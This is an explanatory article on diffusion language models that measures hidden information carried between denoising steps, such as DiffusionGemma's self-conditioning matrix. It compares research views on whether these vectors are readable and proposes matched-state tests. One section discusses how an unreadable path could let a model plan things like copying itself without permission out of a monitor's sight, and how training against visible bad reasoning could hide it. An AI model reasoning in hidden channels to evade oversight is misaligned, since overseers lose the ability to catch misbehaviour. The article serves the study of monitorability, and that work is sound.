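# Measuring hidden information carried between denoising steps in diffusion language models

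## What one denoising step hands to the next

A diffusion language model writes text by repeatedly revising a whole block of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they add one token at a time from left to right and never change a token they have written. A diffusion model starts with a fixed-length block of noise, usually called the canvas, and turns it into text over several rounds, much as image generators turn random pixels into a picture. In each round, called a denoising step, the model processes the whole canvas, and a sampling rule then writes a revised one.

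The appeal of diffusion language models is speed, since one denoising step can settle many tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Cornell University, describes open models from Google and NVIDIA and a commercial model from Inception, and reports speeds of thousands of tokens a second on standard hardware.

Between steps, the canvas is text that anyone running the model can print, though it is often garbled. If the next step works from the canvas alone, a reader of the canvas can see everything that can affect the rest of the answer. Some models also pass on vectors, stored activations or lists of scores that never appear on the canvas. Measuring what these contribute requires knowing exactly what passes from step to step, which depends on how the model denoises.

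### Masks and random tokens

Developers train a diffusion model by damaging real text and teaching a neural network to restore it. Pixels take damage easily, because one can add a little random brightness to each, but a word has no nearby value to drift to. Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, give a formula that covers both common solutions:

$$q(z_t \mid x) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(z_t;\ \alpha_t\,x + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi\big)$$

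Here $x$ is the original token at some position, $z_t$ is the token at that position at noise level $t$, and Cat denotes a categorical distribution. The noising process keeps the original token with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise replaces it with a draw from the distribution $\pi$. The probability $\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 for clean text to about 0 for pure noise.

In masked diffusion, $\pi$ puts all its weight on a special mask symbol, so every damaged position becomes a mask. Generation starts with every position masked. At each step, the network computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each masked position. The sampler fills some of these positions and leaves the rest masked, and the process repeats until no masks remain. Filling every position at once can produce tokens that don't fit together, because the sampler draws the tokens within a step independently.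 Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a model that produces "she sell" where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

Samplers differ in how they choose which positions to fill. According to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the standard sampler chooses them at random, regardless of the model's predictions, and never changes a token once it is filled. LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter masked model used in much of the research, chooses by confidence. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes its sampler, which takes the most likely token at every masked position and records its probability. The sampler keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities and masks the rest again, so that the number of filled positions grows on a fixed schedule.

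In uniform-noise diffusion, $\pi$ spreads its weight evenly over the whole vocabulary, so a corrupted position holds a random token. Generation starts from random tokens, and the model may revise any of them at any step. Google's developer guide *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents this as a fix for a limitation of masked models, in which a token that has replaced a mask stays the same even if the text around it changes. Masked models can also revise tokens through remasking, which masks some filled positions again so that the network can make new predictions for them. Kuleshov and colleagues report that masked models typically train faster and predict held-out text better, while uniform-noise models sample faster.

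The choice between a masked and a uniform-noise canvas also affects whether a reader can tell which tokens are committed. A committed token is one that the sampler has accepted at its position, though some samplers may revise it later. On a masked canvas, the committed positions are easy to see because every other position shows the mask symbol. A uniform-noise canvas has no such marker, so the word "river" at position 40 may be a committed token or a random draw.

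### Why a plain masked model is stateless

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*, write the generation process of a standard model as

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t), \qquad x_{t-1} = \mathcal{S}(h_t)$$

The steps count down from $T$, where the canvas is all masks, to 0, where it is finished text. Each factor gives the probability of the next canvas given only the current one. At each step, the network computes $h_t$, a long vector of activations for every position. The sampling rule $\mathcal{S}$ reduces these vectors to tokens and masks, and the program then discards the vectors. The next step computes new activations from the tokens. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that most sampling procedures carry only token-level information between steps.

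The visible state consists of the prompt, the tokens on the canvas, the positions that are masked, and the step number, which is included because the sampler's schedule usually depends on it. The hidden state is everything else that one step passes to the next. A stateless model has no hidden state. If one stopped such a model halfway, copied the visible state to another machine, and resumed there, the possible endings and their probabilities would be the same.

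Jo and colleagues illustrate what gets lost with a two-token vocabulary. In one run the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and in another, 0.20 and 0.80. If the sampler draws the second token both times, the two canvases are identical at that position, and the next step receives no information about the difference in probabilities. They call this the sampling wall.

The pattern of masks carries some information about earlier computation from one denoising step to the next. LLaDA's sampler fills the positions where the model was most confident, so the pattern is a rough record of past confidence. This record is not hidden information, because it is part of the visible sequence. The sampler does not keep its old scores. At each step, it assigns a confidence of 1 to every token already in place and computes new probabilities for the masked positions from the current sequence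 alone. If the sampler chose positions at random, the mask pattern would not record past confidence.

### Four kinds of carrier

The simplest way to break the stateless property is self-conditioning, which feeds the model's predictions from the previous step back in as an extra input. The method is not peculiar to uniform-noise models. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a masked model that uses it in the form

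$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_t, t, \hat{x}_0) = f_\theta\big(x_t + \mathrm{proj}(\hat{x}_0),\, t\big)$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the earlier prediction, a full probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position, and proj turns it into a vector of the right size to add to the token's own. The purpose is to help with the "she sell" problem: each position receives the model's current estimate of its neighbours before any of them has become a definite token. When the developers removed self-conditioning, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 69.0 to 214.0 in their test at 50% masking. Jo and colleagues hand over a vector from inside the network instead of the predictions, since a distribution over the vocabulary is usually much larger. They add the vector, after normalisation, to the embedding of the current token, and it starts at zero on the first step.

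Reused caches are a less obvious carrier, because engineers introduced them to save time, not to pass on information. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, relates positions to one another through attention, which uses a key vector and a value vector computed for each position at each layer. In an autoregressive model, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values never change after they are first computed, and reusing them is exact. In a diffusion model, attention usually runs in both directions, so a change anywhere on the canvas changes the keys and values everywhere. *Affix Cache for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this includes the prompt, even though its tokens never change. Stored entries therefore become outdated, and reusing them gives an approximation.

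Caching methods differ in how much staleness they allow. Fast-dLLM denoises the canvas in sub-blocks. According to *EntropyCache* (2026), it freezes the keys and values outside the current block and refreshes them only at the block's boundary. dKV-Cache stores the keys and values of tokens the sampler has already filled in and refreshes them at intervals. dLLM-Cache, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), also stores the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. It updates the prompt's entries much less often than the answer's, and between full refreshes it recomputes only the tokens whose value vectors have changed most.

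A stale cache entry reflects the canvas at the time the entry was computed. Suppose two runs reach the same half-finished canvas, but one filled in "Paris" before "capital" and the other filled in "capital" first. A stateless model would treat the two runs the same way from then on. With a dKV-style cache, the entry for "Paris" was computed without "capital" on the canvas in the first run and with it in the second. The cache therefore carries information about the order in which the sampler committed tokens, which the visible tokens do not show.

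Developers can also add a learned memory, a set of vectors that the model is trained to write to and read from across steps. Xia and colleagues added memory slots, and Zhong and colleagues added a recurrent path, both to masked models that had no learned memory.

The last group of carriers lies outside the network. A sampler may keep records, such as confidence scores or the order in which it accepted tokens, and use them to decide what happens next. He, Renz and colleagues (2025) propose one such sampler in *MDPO*, using a method called Running Confidence Remasking. LLaDA's own rule freezes a token after it survives one ranking. He and colleagues object that early tokens often survive with low confidence because everything else at that stage was worse. Their sampler stores the highest confidence the model has reached so far at each position. At each step it remasks the positions where this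 maximum is lowest, so a low-confidence early token can be masked again after others overtake it.

The network never receives these scores, so a researcher who inspects only its inputs would miss them. They still belong to the hidden state, because two runs with the same canvas but different running maxima can mask different positions and then diverge.

### DiffusionGemma

What one denoising step passes to the next has been studied most directly in DiffusionGemma. Google DeepMind built this model by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time, and released the weights. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a uniform-noise model with a canvas of 256 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, identifies two things that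 pass between the model's steps, the canvas and a self-conditioning matrix with one row for each position.

1. The network reads the prompt once, with one-directional attention, and stores the keys and values. The program fills the canvas with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000 and sets the self-conditioning matrix to zero.
2. The network takes the canvas, the matrix and the stored prompt, and computes a score for every vocabulary item at every position.
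3. The sampler divides the scores by a temperature and converts them to probabilities. The temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the schedule, and lower values concentrate the probability on the leading candidates.
4. From these probabilities the program computes a new self-conditioning matrix.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, accepts the candidates in the positions with the least uncertainty, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
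6. The loop returns to the second stage with the new canvas and the new matrix, for at most 48 steps. A stopping rule usually ends it sooner, after about 12 on average.

Engels and colleagues give the matrix at step $t$, counting upwards from the start, as

$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{\ell}^{\,t})\, W_E$$

where $\hat{\ell}^{\,t}$ holds the scores after division by the temperature, softmax converts them to probabilities, and $W_E$ is the embedding table, which lists one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Every row of $S^t$ is therefore a weighted sum of token embeddings, with the probabilities as weights. If the model gives "red" 60% and "dark" 40% at some position, the row is 0.6 times the vector for "red" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dark". The canvas can show only one token there. At the next step a small network transforms the matrix and adds the result to the embeddings of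 the canvas tokens.

The acceptance rule in the fifth stage uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The sampler sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts each position if the entropies before it add up to no more than 0.1. For example, suppose five positions have entropies 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 1.10. The entropies before the fourth position add up to 0.09, so the sampler accepts it even though its own entropy is 0.20. The entropies before the fifth add up to 0.29, so the sampler rejects it. Every step accepts at least one token because the position with the lowest entropy has none before it.

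Engels and colleagues note that the sampler recomputes the accepted set from scratch at each step, so it can accept a token at step 5 and replace it with noise at step 6.

After each step, the canvas holds 256 tokens, some accepted and the others random, with nothing to mark which is which. Late in a run, a reader could probably pick out the random ones, because a random word seldom fits its sentence. Early on, when there are only a few accepted tokens among two hundred random ones, the canvas alone gives little indication of which are which. The self-conditioning matrix separates them far better. Where the model was nearly certain of a token, the matrix row is close to that token's embedding, and elsewhere the row is a blend of embeddings.

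Rejected positions are also where the matrix can add the most. The random token there is unrelated to the model's prediction, but the row in $S^t$ still holds a compressed version of that prediction. The matrix also has a much larger capacity than the canvas. A choice among 262,000 tokens amounts to about 18 bits, which limits the canvas to roughly 4,600 bits. The matrix consists of 256 long vectors of continuous numbers and can hold far more, though the model may not use all of that capacity. This is why Engels and colleagues begin with the model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable state.

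DiffusionGemma's sampler also keeps one record outside the canvas, the most likely token at each position in the previous step. The loop stops early when the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position matches this record. The record affects only whether the loop ends, at a point where the predictions have nearly stopped changing, so it probably has little influence on the text.

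This hidden state is discarded when the canvas is finished. The program appends the finished tokens to the prompt, and the network processes them to extend its stored keys and values. The next canvas starts from new random tokens and a matrix of zeros. The matrix can therefore carry information through at most 48 steps and 256 positions of text, and only readable tokens pass to the next block.

### Carry-over as a quantity

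A hidden state is a place where information could travel. Whether any does is a separate matter, and it needs a definition strict enough to return zero when the canvas already holds everything relevant. Information theory supplies one. Let $V$ be the visible state after some step, $Z$ the hidden state, and $Y$ the later output. The carry-over is the mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$, given $V$:

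$$I(Y; Z \mid V) = H(Y \mid V) - H(Y \mid V, Z)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the later output given only the visible state. The second is the uncertainty given both the visible and hidden states. Their difference, in bits, is how much the hidden state helps to predict the output beyond what the visible state allows.

Suppose the hidden state contains a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the next token follows it 90% of the time. The canvas gives no clue to the bit. Without it, the next token is an even bet, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With it, the uncertainty is

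$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

so the carry-over is about 0.53 bits. Now suppose the canvas already shows the bit. A reader of the canvas can predict the next token 90% of the time without any access to the hidden state, both terms equal 0.47, and the carry-over is zero. The vector is the same and the model may well use it, but it adds nothing.

If the canvas only partly reveals the bit, through a hint that matches it nine times in ten, the reader can predict the token 82% of the time from the hint alone, and the carry-over drops to about 0.21 bits. If the canvas gave no hint but the next token followed the hidden bit only 60% of the time, the carry-over would be 0.03 bits. The measure therefore depends on both how much information the hidden state contains and how much the model uses it, so a vector full of information that never affects the output has no carry-over.

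Applying the definition requires deciding what counts as later output. A hidden state might leave the next canvas unchanged but pass its content into the following hidden state and alter the text three steps later. A test that compared only the next canvas would then measure zero, while a test on the finished answer would detect the effect. The definition must also exclude the random seed, a stored number that the program updates at every step and that determines all later random draws. If the seed counted as hidden state, even a plain masked model would appear to carry a lot of hidden information.

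The carry-over also doesn't measure whether the hidden information improves the text. A badly stale cache can make the text worse by pushing it in a direction that a fresh computation would not have taken, and this raises the carry-over just as a useful memory would. A positive carry-over and a benchmark gain can each occur without the other.

### Needed and extra

Deleting a carrier and observing what breaks shows how much the model relies on it, but doesn't measure the hidden information it holds. For example, an autoregressive model that lost its stored keys and values mid-sentence and could not recompute them would be unable to continue. Yet the program can rebuild this cache exactly from the tokens, so the cache adds no information beyond them and its carry-over is zero. The same is true of the stored prompt in DiffusionGemma, because the network reads it with one-directional attention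 and the canvas never alters it.

The distinction is easy to miss with caches, because the same word covers both sorts. *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that compression methods for autoregressive models treat the stored entries as an exact reference, whereas in a bidirectional diffusion model the reused cache is already an approximation to full recomputation. Deleting that cache and recomputing from the canvas would restore the stateless model, which is slower and usually a little more accurate. The cache is therefore dispensable, but unlike an exact cache, it can carry extra information in the differences between its old entries and fresh ones.

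It is hard to tell whether self-conditioning helps by carrying information between steps or by giving the network more computation. During training, PreDiff-LM's network first makes a preliminary prediction from the damaged text, then a refined one from the same text plus the preliminary prediction. Jo and colleagues train their hidden vector similarly, with two passes over one input. In both schemes the extra input is a fixed function of text the network already has, so it adds a second round of computation but no new information. During generation, however, the fed-back prediction comes from the previous step, which had a different canvas, and may contain something that the current canvas has lost. Performance dropped sharply when PreDiff-LM's developers removed self-conditioning, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because the drop could come entirely from the missing round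 of computation.

Rebuilding the self-conditioning vectors can show that they carry no information beyond the current canvas. The test runs a preliminary pass over the canvas with the self-conditioning input set to zero, then uses that prediction in place of the one handed down from the previous step. If the later output has the same distribution with the rebuilt vectors as with the originals, for every original that could accompany that canvas, the originals held nothing extra. If the distributions differ, the originals may have held extra information, but the difference could also arise because the network seldom receives vectors like the rebuilt ones in normal use.

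Whether an observer can rebuild the self-conditioning signal also depends on how many past canvases they have kept. DiffusionGemma computes the matrix after each step from the prompt, along with the canvas and matrix that went into that step, and the first matrix is all zeros. Someone who had saved every canvas could therefore rerun the network and recover each matrix, up to rounding. The signal has no carry-over given the full series of canvases, but it may have a good deal given only the latest one, which is all that a plain masked model would have to work with.

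## Three views of what is carried and why it matters

Researchers would disagree about whether to welcome evidence that the vectors passed between steps hold information missing from the latest canvas. Developers of masked models mostly complain that their models carry too little from step to step. Researchers at Google DeepMind who examined DiffusionGemma accept that it carries dense vectors, but argue that people can read most of what is in them. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that people should use a model's design to decide whether a path counts as readable, before testing what information it carries.

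### Tokens alone, and what they lose

Xia and colleagues call the loss of information between steps the "Information Island" issue. They argue that the discarded activations hold predictions of individual tokens, as well as relations between distant positions, partial results, and constraints on the whole text, such as which variables a program has defined. At the next step, the model has to recompute all of this from partly masked text with a different pattern of masks, and may reach a different result. A correct inference can be "weakened, overwritten, or inconsistently re-derived". The problem should be worst in mathematics and programming, because later parts of an answer depend on earlier results staying fixed.

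They print one run step by step. In the fifth step shown, the network's guess for the full passage already includes the correct sentence, "She bakes 4 eggs for her friends". The sampler keeps the text through "She bakes" and masks the rest, so the next step must produce "4 eggs for her friends" again. It does, and so does the step after that. The example therefore illustrates the repeated work better than drift.

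Their evidence for drift comes from a subset of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. LLaDA's final answer was correct on 63% of these problems, but at least one of its full guesses along the way was correct on 79%. So on about one problem in six, the right answer appeared and later vanished. This gap probably overstates how much a memory could help, because a run of 256 steps has 256 chances to produce the right answer, sometimes by luck, and a memory would preserve wrong guesses as well as right ones.

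Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026), in *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*, make a narrower complaint, about the predictions alone. In the sampling rule they start from, a masked position stays masked through a step with probability

$$\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is, as before, the probability that a token has escaped the noise at level $t$. If $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in one step, 87.5% of the masked positions stay masked. The network has just computed a distribution over the vocabulary for each of them, and the program throws all of these away. The next step finds the same mask symbol whether the discarded prediction was nearly certain or a blind guess. Over a whole run the waste adds up. A canvas of 100 positions that fills ten at a time needs 550 predictions and uses 100. Cardei and colleagues expect the loss to matter most when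 a model takes few steps, since each step then has to make more progress.

Much of this loss is lost computation rather than lost information. If the sampler never changes a filled token, each canvas contains every token of the canvas before it. Anyone who knew which tokens were new could mask them, rerun the network, and recover the earlier activations. The later canvas lacks only the order in which the sampler filled the positions, which is at most about 118 bits for 32 tokens filled one at a time. Any memory added to such a model could carry no more than this beyond the canvas, because it would be a function of the earlier canvases. A memory could thus raise scores by saving repeated computation while carrying little information that the canvas lacks. Samplers that remask filled positions lose more, because the old token disappears from the canvas.

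### Vectors that hold guesses

DiffusionGemma already passes predictions from one step to the next, so the Information Island criticism applies to it much less. The concern is instead that a model that passes vectors between steps might do some of its reasoning where nobody can read it. This matters because many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer, and developers read it (or have another model read it) to catch misbehaviour.

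Engels and colleagues, who worked with the team that built DiffusionGemma, divide the concern into two questions. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state. Algorithmic transparency is whether those snapshots are enough to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Their reassuring argument mainly concerns variable transparency and has three steps.

Each vector carried between steps is a weighted blend of token embeddings, so an observer who saves the weights can describe it in tokens without decoding the vector itself. Engels and colleagues kept only the few tokens with the largest weights and found that benchmark scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the unlikely tokens contribute little to performance. They then compared the remaining tokens with the finished text. Most matched the final token at the same position or a nearby one,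 or were similar in meaning to one of these. They conclude that the states the model relies on are "primarily guesses for current and neighboring tokens".

Guesses about neighbouring positions are common because the model often settles on a word before it settles where the word goes. When Engels and colleagues asked for a function that checks whether brackets balance, the model spread the word "bracket" over a long stretch of the function's description before fixing its final positions. They also asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. By the third step, the predictions were a roughly even mixture of two versions of the text, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer that moved every later word one position along. A vector from that mixture would look odd on its own, but the candidates behind it are easy to follow.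 Engels and colleagues also looked for a more troubling kind of mixture, in which the model holds two texts with quite different meanings at once, but did not find convincing evidence of it.

Vectors made of guesses can still have carry-over, especially at positions where the sampler has rejected the guess. Engels and colleagues claim only that a person can read the guesses after printing them. They acknowledge that someone has to extract the guesses at every step, and that a monitor that reads them all has far more text to get through.

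They also warn that the result may not hold for other models. DiffusionGemma sends its predictions through the embedding table, which pulls what it passes on towards the vectors of real tokens, and a different architecture might not do this. Heavy training that rewards only correct final results could also make the vectors more opaque, and future models may have much larger canvases. Even for DiffusionGemma they call the argument "not airtight", because people who label a translated vector "interpretable" may mistake deceptive reasoning for harmless guesswork.

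One of their own cases shows why a reader may need more than the finished text. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a term ended in the digit 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was visible in the intermediate predictions but not in the final answer.

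### Judging the design

How much hidden reasoning DiffusionGemma can do depends heavily on whether its vectors count as readable. Engels and colleagues estimate that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if they don't, and 1.1 times if they do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind introduced this measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They left users to decide whether vectors count as readable and suggested two ways to decide.

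One approach is to test directly whether a reader can understand the state. Evaluators show only the state to a person or another model, ask questions about the original model's reasoning, and check the answers against known facts. The other approach is to consider what training optimised the state to do. If training pushed the state to imitate human writing, it should use words roughly as people do, because predicting human writing requires that. This argument weakens as training adds other incentives, such as rewards for solving hard problems.

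*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) bases a rule on the argument from training. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it outputs tokens whose meanings come from pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict a large body of human-made material. The point does not count if developers have retrained the model to use those tokens as a code for another kind of data. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment can apply the rule before training begins.

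Much of the rule's appeal is that developers can use it to choose between designs before there are any vectors to test. Testing a finished model also leaves many questions open, such as which tasks to use and how hard to push the model to show what it can do. Sheffield and colleagues accept that their rule ignores some training choices that affect how readable a model's reasoning is, and offer it as a complement to direct tests.

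LLaDA and Dream, both masked models, pass their rule because each step takes in and puts out tokens and masks. DiffusionGemma fails. Sheffield and colleagues point out that pre-training never includes blends of token embeddings, which some designs feed to a model. In ordinary text a token means "X is the next word in this sequence", whereas a blend stands for "a combination of plausible words". They argue that even a blend that exactly matched a real word's vector would not mean what the word means. They consider the attempt by Engels and colleagues to read DiffusionGemma's vectors worthwhile, but doubt that such methods can fully replace reading a chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

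The rule reflects a concern about what a model could do, which a test of its current behaviour may miss. Some behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a model planning to run copies of itself without permission, seems to need a long series of steps, each depending on the last. If a model has to write those steps down, an overseer has a chance to read them, but a model with a long unreadable path could plan without writing the plan down. Developers' habit of training against visibly bad reasoning might encourage this, because the bad reasoning that survives would be the hidden part. Even if the vectors contain only harmless guesses today, the path would still exist.

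A rule that ignores content can be too lenient or too strict. Tokens that drift into gibberish during later training still pass, because the rule depends on where their meanings came from. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, since the whole canvas changes at once and its intermediate states may look garbled. They considered a stricter version that would let a model output only a few tokens at a time, but left it out of their main definition. The rule is too strict when it rejects a model whose vectors anyone could print as a short list of candidate words.

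Their objections also apply to the remedies for the Information Island problem. Sheffield and colleagues are especially wary of training that sends the error signal backwards through a carried state, because this makes the state useful to the next step without any pressure to keep its meaning. Cardei and colleagues block that signal when they add self-conditioning to a masked model, because otherwise the network could lower its error by distorting its first prediction to help the second, and they want the first to be its best estimate of the text. Xia and colleagues instead let the signal run back through several steps so that their memory learns what to keep. The state carried in the blocked version should stay close to a guess at the text, while nothing in the design of the memory keeps its contents close to words. By Redwood's rule, though, both remedies add an unreadable path to a model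 that had none.

### Where the views part

Matched-state comparisons can test whether the hidden state changes the outcome. If the Information Island argument is right, a model with a memory will continue differently from one that has only the tokens, and better. The readable-guesses argument is also compatible with large differences, provided that the printed candidates account for them. It would count against that argument if two runs with the same canvas and nearly the same leading candidates reached different answers more often than chance would produce. The Redwood argument doesn't depend on the result, since a path that carries nothing important in one model may carry more in the next.

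If memory improves reasoning, developers have a reason to build more of it, whatever overseers prefer. If a few tokens per position work as well as the full vector, developers can use the readable version with little loss in performance, and there is less reason to disagree about which to use. However, a model might score just as well on a benchmark without the full vector but, when the vector is available, use it for something the benchmark doesn't measure.

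Probes can help test the claim by Xia and colleagues that activations hold partial reasoning as well as token predictions. That claim concerns activations inside the network, whereas DiffusionGemma's matrix carries only what survives conversion to a distribution over words, so it could be true alongside the account that Engels and colleagues give. A probe would challenge their account if it recovered information from the matrix that appeared neither on the canvas nor among the leading candidates, such as the subtotal of a sum. Researchers would still have to show that the model used the subtotal.

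Experiments cannot settle who should decide whether a vector is readable. Engels and colleagues would have evaluators examine each new model and repeat the examination as designs change. Under Redwood's rule, whoever reads the design decides, before there is a model to examine. An evaluator who wrongly judges a vector readable may miss reasoning that matters, while a rule that wrongly classifies one as unreadable may keep developers from building a faster or more capable model for no gain in safety.

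## Whether runs with the same visible tokens can end differently

To find out whether a hidden state affects the rest of an answer, a researcher can stop a model halfway, keep the canvas as it is, and finish the text many times with different hidden states. This is a matched-state comparison. For a model like DiffusionGemma it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and stop after a chosen step, say the fourth. Save the canvas, the step number and the self-conditioning matrix. Call this run A.
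2. Save the matrix from another run, the donor, at the same step. Ideally the donor had reached the same canvas.
3. Load run A's canvas with run A's own matrix and finish the answer 100 times, using 100 different random seeds.
4. Load the same canvas with the donor's matrix and finish the answer 100 times, using the same 100 seeds.
5. Compare the next canvases and the final answers.

Sharing the seeds makes chance affect both sides alike, so a real difference is easier to detect. The program has to tie each random number to a step and a position. If it draws numbers in sequence as needed, and the donor's matrix leads the sampler to accept one extra position, every later draw may shift by one, so that the two runs no longer use the same random number at the same step and position.

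Comparing the next canvases requires no sampling. In DiffusionGemma, the canvas and the matrix together fix the network's scores, and with them the positions that the sampler accepts. The probability of any particular next canvas $o$ is therefore

$$P(o) = \prod_{i \in A} p_i(o_i)\ \prod_{i \notin A} \frac{1}{N}$$

where $A$ is the set of accepted positions, $p_i$ is the model's distribution at position $i$, and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 262,000. A researcher can calculate this under both matrices and compare the results position by position. Final answers depend on all the remaining steps, which have far too many possible routes to add up, so they have to be sampled.

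Two runs can have the same distribution for the next canvas and still give different answers, because the next matrix can contain different predictions at the rejected positions. If the scores agree at every position, the next matrix is also the same, and nothing after that can differ.

### A worked example with its controls

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet, and run A is heading for "G, J". The table gives invented results for 100 continuations from run A's canvas with each of five matrices.

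| Matrix supplied with run A's canvas | Answer J | Answer K | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A's own | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Run A's own, with fresh seeds | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| From a run that also ended in J | 77 | 14 | 9 |
| Random, of equal size | 74 | 13 | 13 |
| From a run that ended in K | 55 | 38 | 7 |

The donor that ended in K lowers the share of J answers from 80% to 55%, a gap of 25 points. If the two sets of continuations were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

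$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 points, so the gap is about four standard errors. Shared seeds usually improve on this. If 30 seeds gave J only with run A's matrix and 5 gave J only with the donor's, the standard error falls to 5.4 points.

In that case 35 of the 100 seeds changed their result, but that count overstates the effect. The carry-over depends on the proportions, and a tiny change to the matrix can leave those unchanged by tipping as many seeds towards J as away from it. If both matrices were equally likely to accompany this canvas, a gap between 80% and 55% would provide only about 0.05 bits of information about whether the answer is J, because J is the most likely answer either way.

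The other rows help rule out explanations besides carried information. Reloading run A's matrix with the same seeds should reproduce all 100 answers exactly, which checks that the program saves and restores the state correctly. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of an image generator, included a similar replay check, in which every run reached its original endpoint exactly. Reloading run A's matrix with fresh seeds measures the noise floor, the difference that sampling alone produces. If J is 80%, two independent batches of 100 will differ by up to about 11 points 95% of the time, so a ten-point gap would be weak evidence. A real five-point gap would need roughly 550 continuations per side to reach two standard errors.

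The donor that also ended in J shows how much damage the swap does when the donor has no different answer to pass on. The random matrix shows how much the model reacts to any disturbance of the same size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language models during training, describes the usual method of replacing an activation with an independently drawn direction scaled to the original's magnitude. In the invented results, the random matrix lowers J by six points and raises K by only one, while the K donor lowers J by 25 and raises K by 26. Damage alone would be unlikely to raise K that much.

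A random vector is a rather weak control for DiffusionGemma, because the matrix normally holds blends of token embeddings and a random direction is unlike any of them. A stricter control would keep the donor's probabilities but assign them to randomly chosen tokens, so each row is still a blend with the same spread. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a related control in an autoregressive model. Its extra donor follows the same rule as the real one but uses different random tokens. The paper credits the replaced components only if the real donor has a larger effect than both the extra donor and the same replacement in randomly chosen components.

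All of these figures are for one canvas. Supporting a claim about the model requires many prompts and several stopping points. The analysis should treat each canvas as a single observation, because even 10,000 continuations from one canvas don't show how another canvas would behave.

### A stateless model as the zero point

Running the same test on a stateless model checks the test itself, because the correct result is known in advance. A plain masked model such as LLaDA has no matrix to swap, but a researcher can still run the full program, exchanging anything the program keeps between steps and continuing with the same seeds. Every pair of runs should end identically. If some don't, the fault is probably in the program, such as a cache left on, random numbers out of sync, or an overlooked sampler record. Small rounding differences on graphics processors can also occasionally change a token.

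Zhong and colleagues built a recurrent version of LLaDA that feeds the last layer's activations from one step into the first layer of the next. In one variant, they trained only the added parts and left LLaDA's own weights unchanged. Switching off the added path in this variant gives plain LLaDA, which must score zero. The same program may score above zero with the path on.

However, a correct zero on a stateless network doesn't validate the donor. Such a network never receives the donor's vectors, so this test can't show how a network with a hidden state would respond to unfamiliar ones.

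### Pairs that would never occur

The carry-over defined earlier averages over the hidden states that occur with a given canvas, and a donor's matrix may not be one of them. DiffusionGemma computes the canvas and the matrix from the same scores, so where the sampler has accepted "eight", the matrix row is close to the embedding of "eight". If the donor had settled on "twelve", the network receives contradictory inputs at that position, which almost never happens in ordinary runs. A large change in the answer might then reflect only how the network handles contradictions. The odd input might also have no effect, and the test would miss information that the network uses in normal runs. Engels and colleagues similarly worry that their own edits to the matrix may overstate its importance because the edited versions are unfamiliar to the model.

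The mismatch can be calculated. The scores that produced the donor's matrix also produced the donor's canvas, so the formula for $P(o)$ gives the probability that those scores would have produced run A's canvas instead. Dividing by the probability under run A's scores gives a ratio:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{donor}}(o)}{P_A(o)}$$

If the donor's and run A's score matrices were equally common to begin with, then by Bayes' rule $R$ is the odds that this canvas came with the donor's matrix rather than run A's. A ratio near 1 means the swapped pair is as natural as the original, and a ratio near zero means the swapped pair would hardly ever occur.

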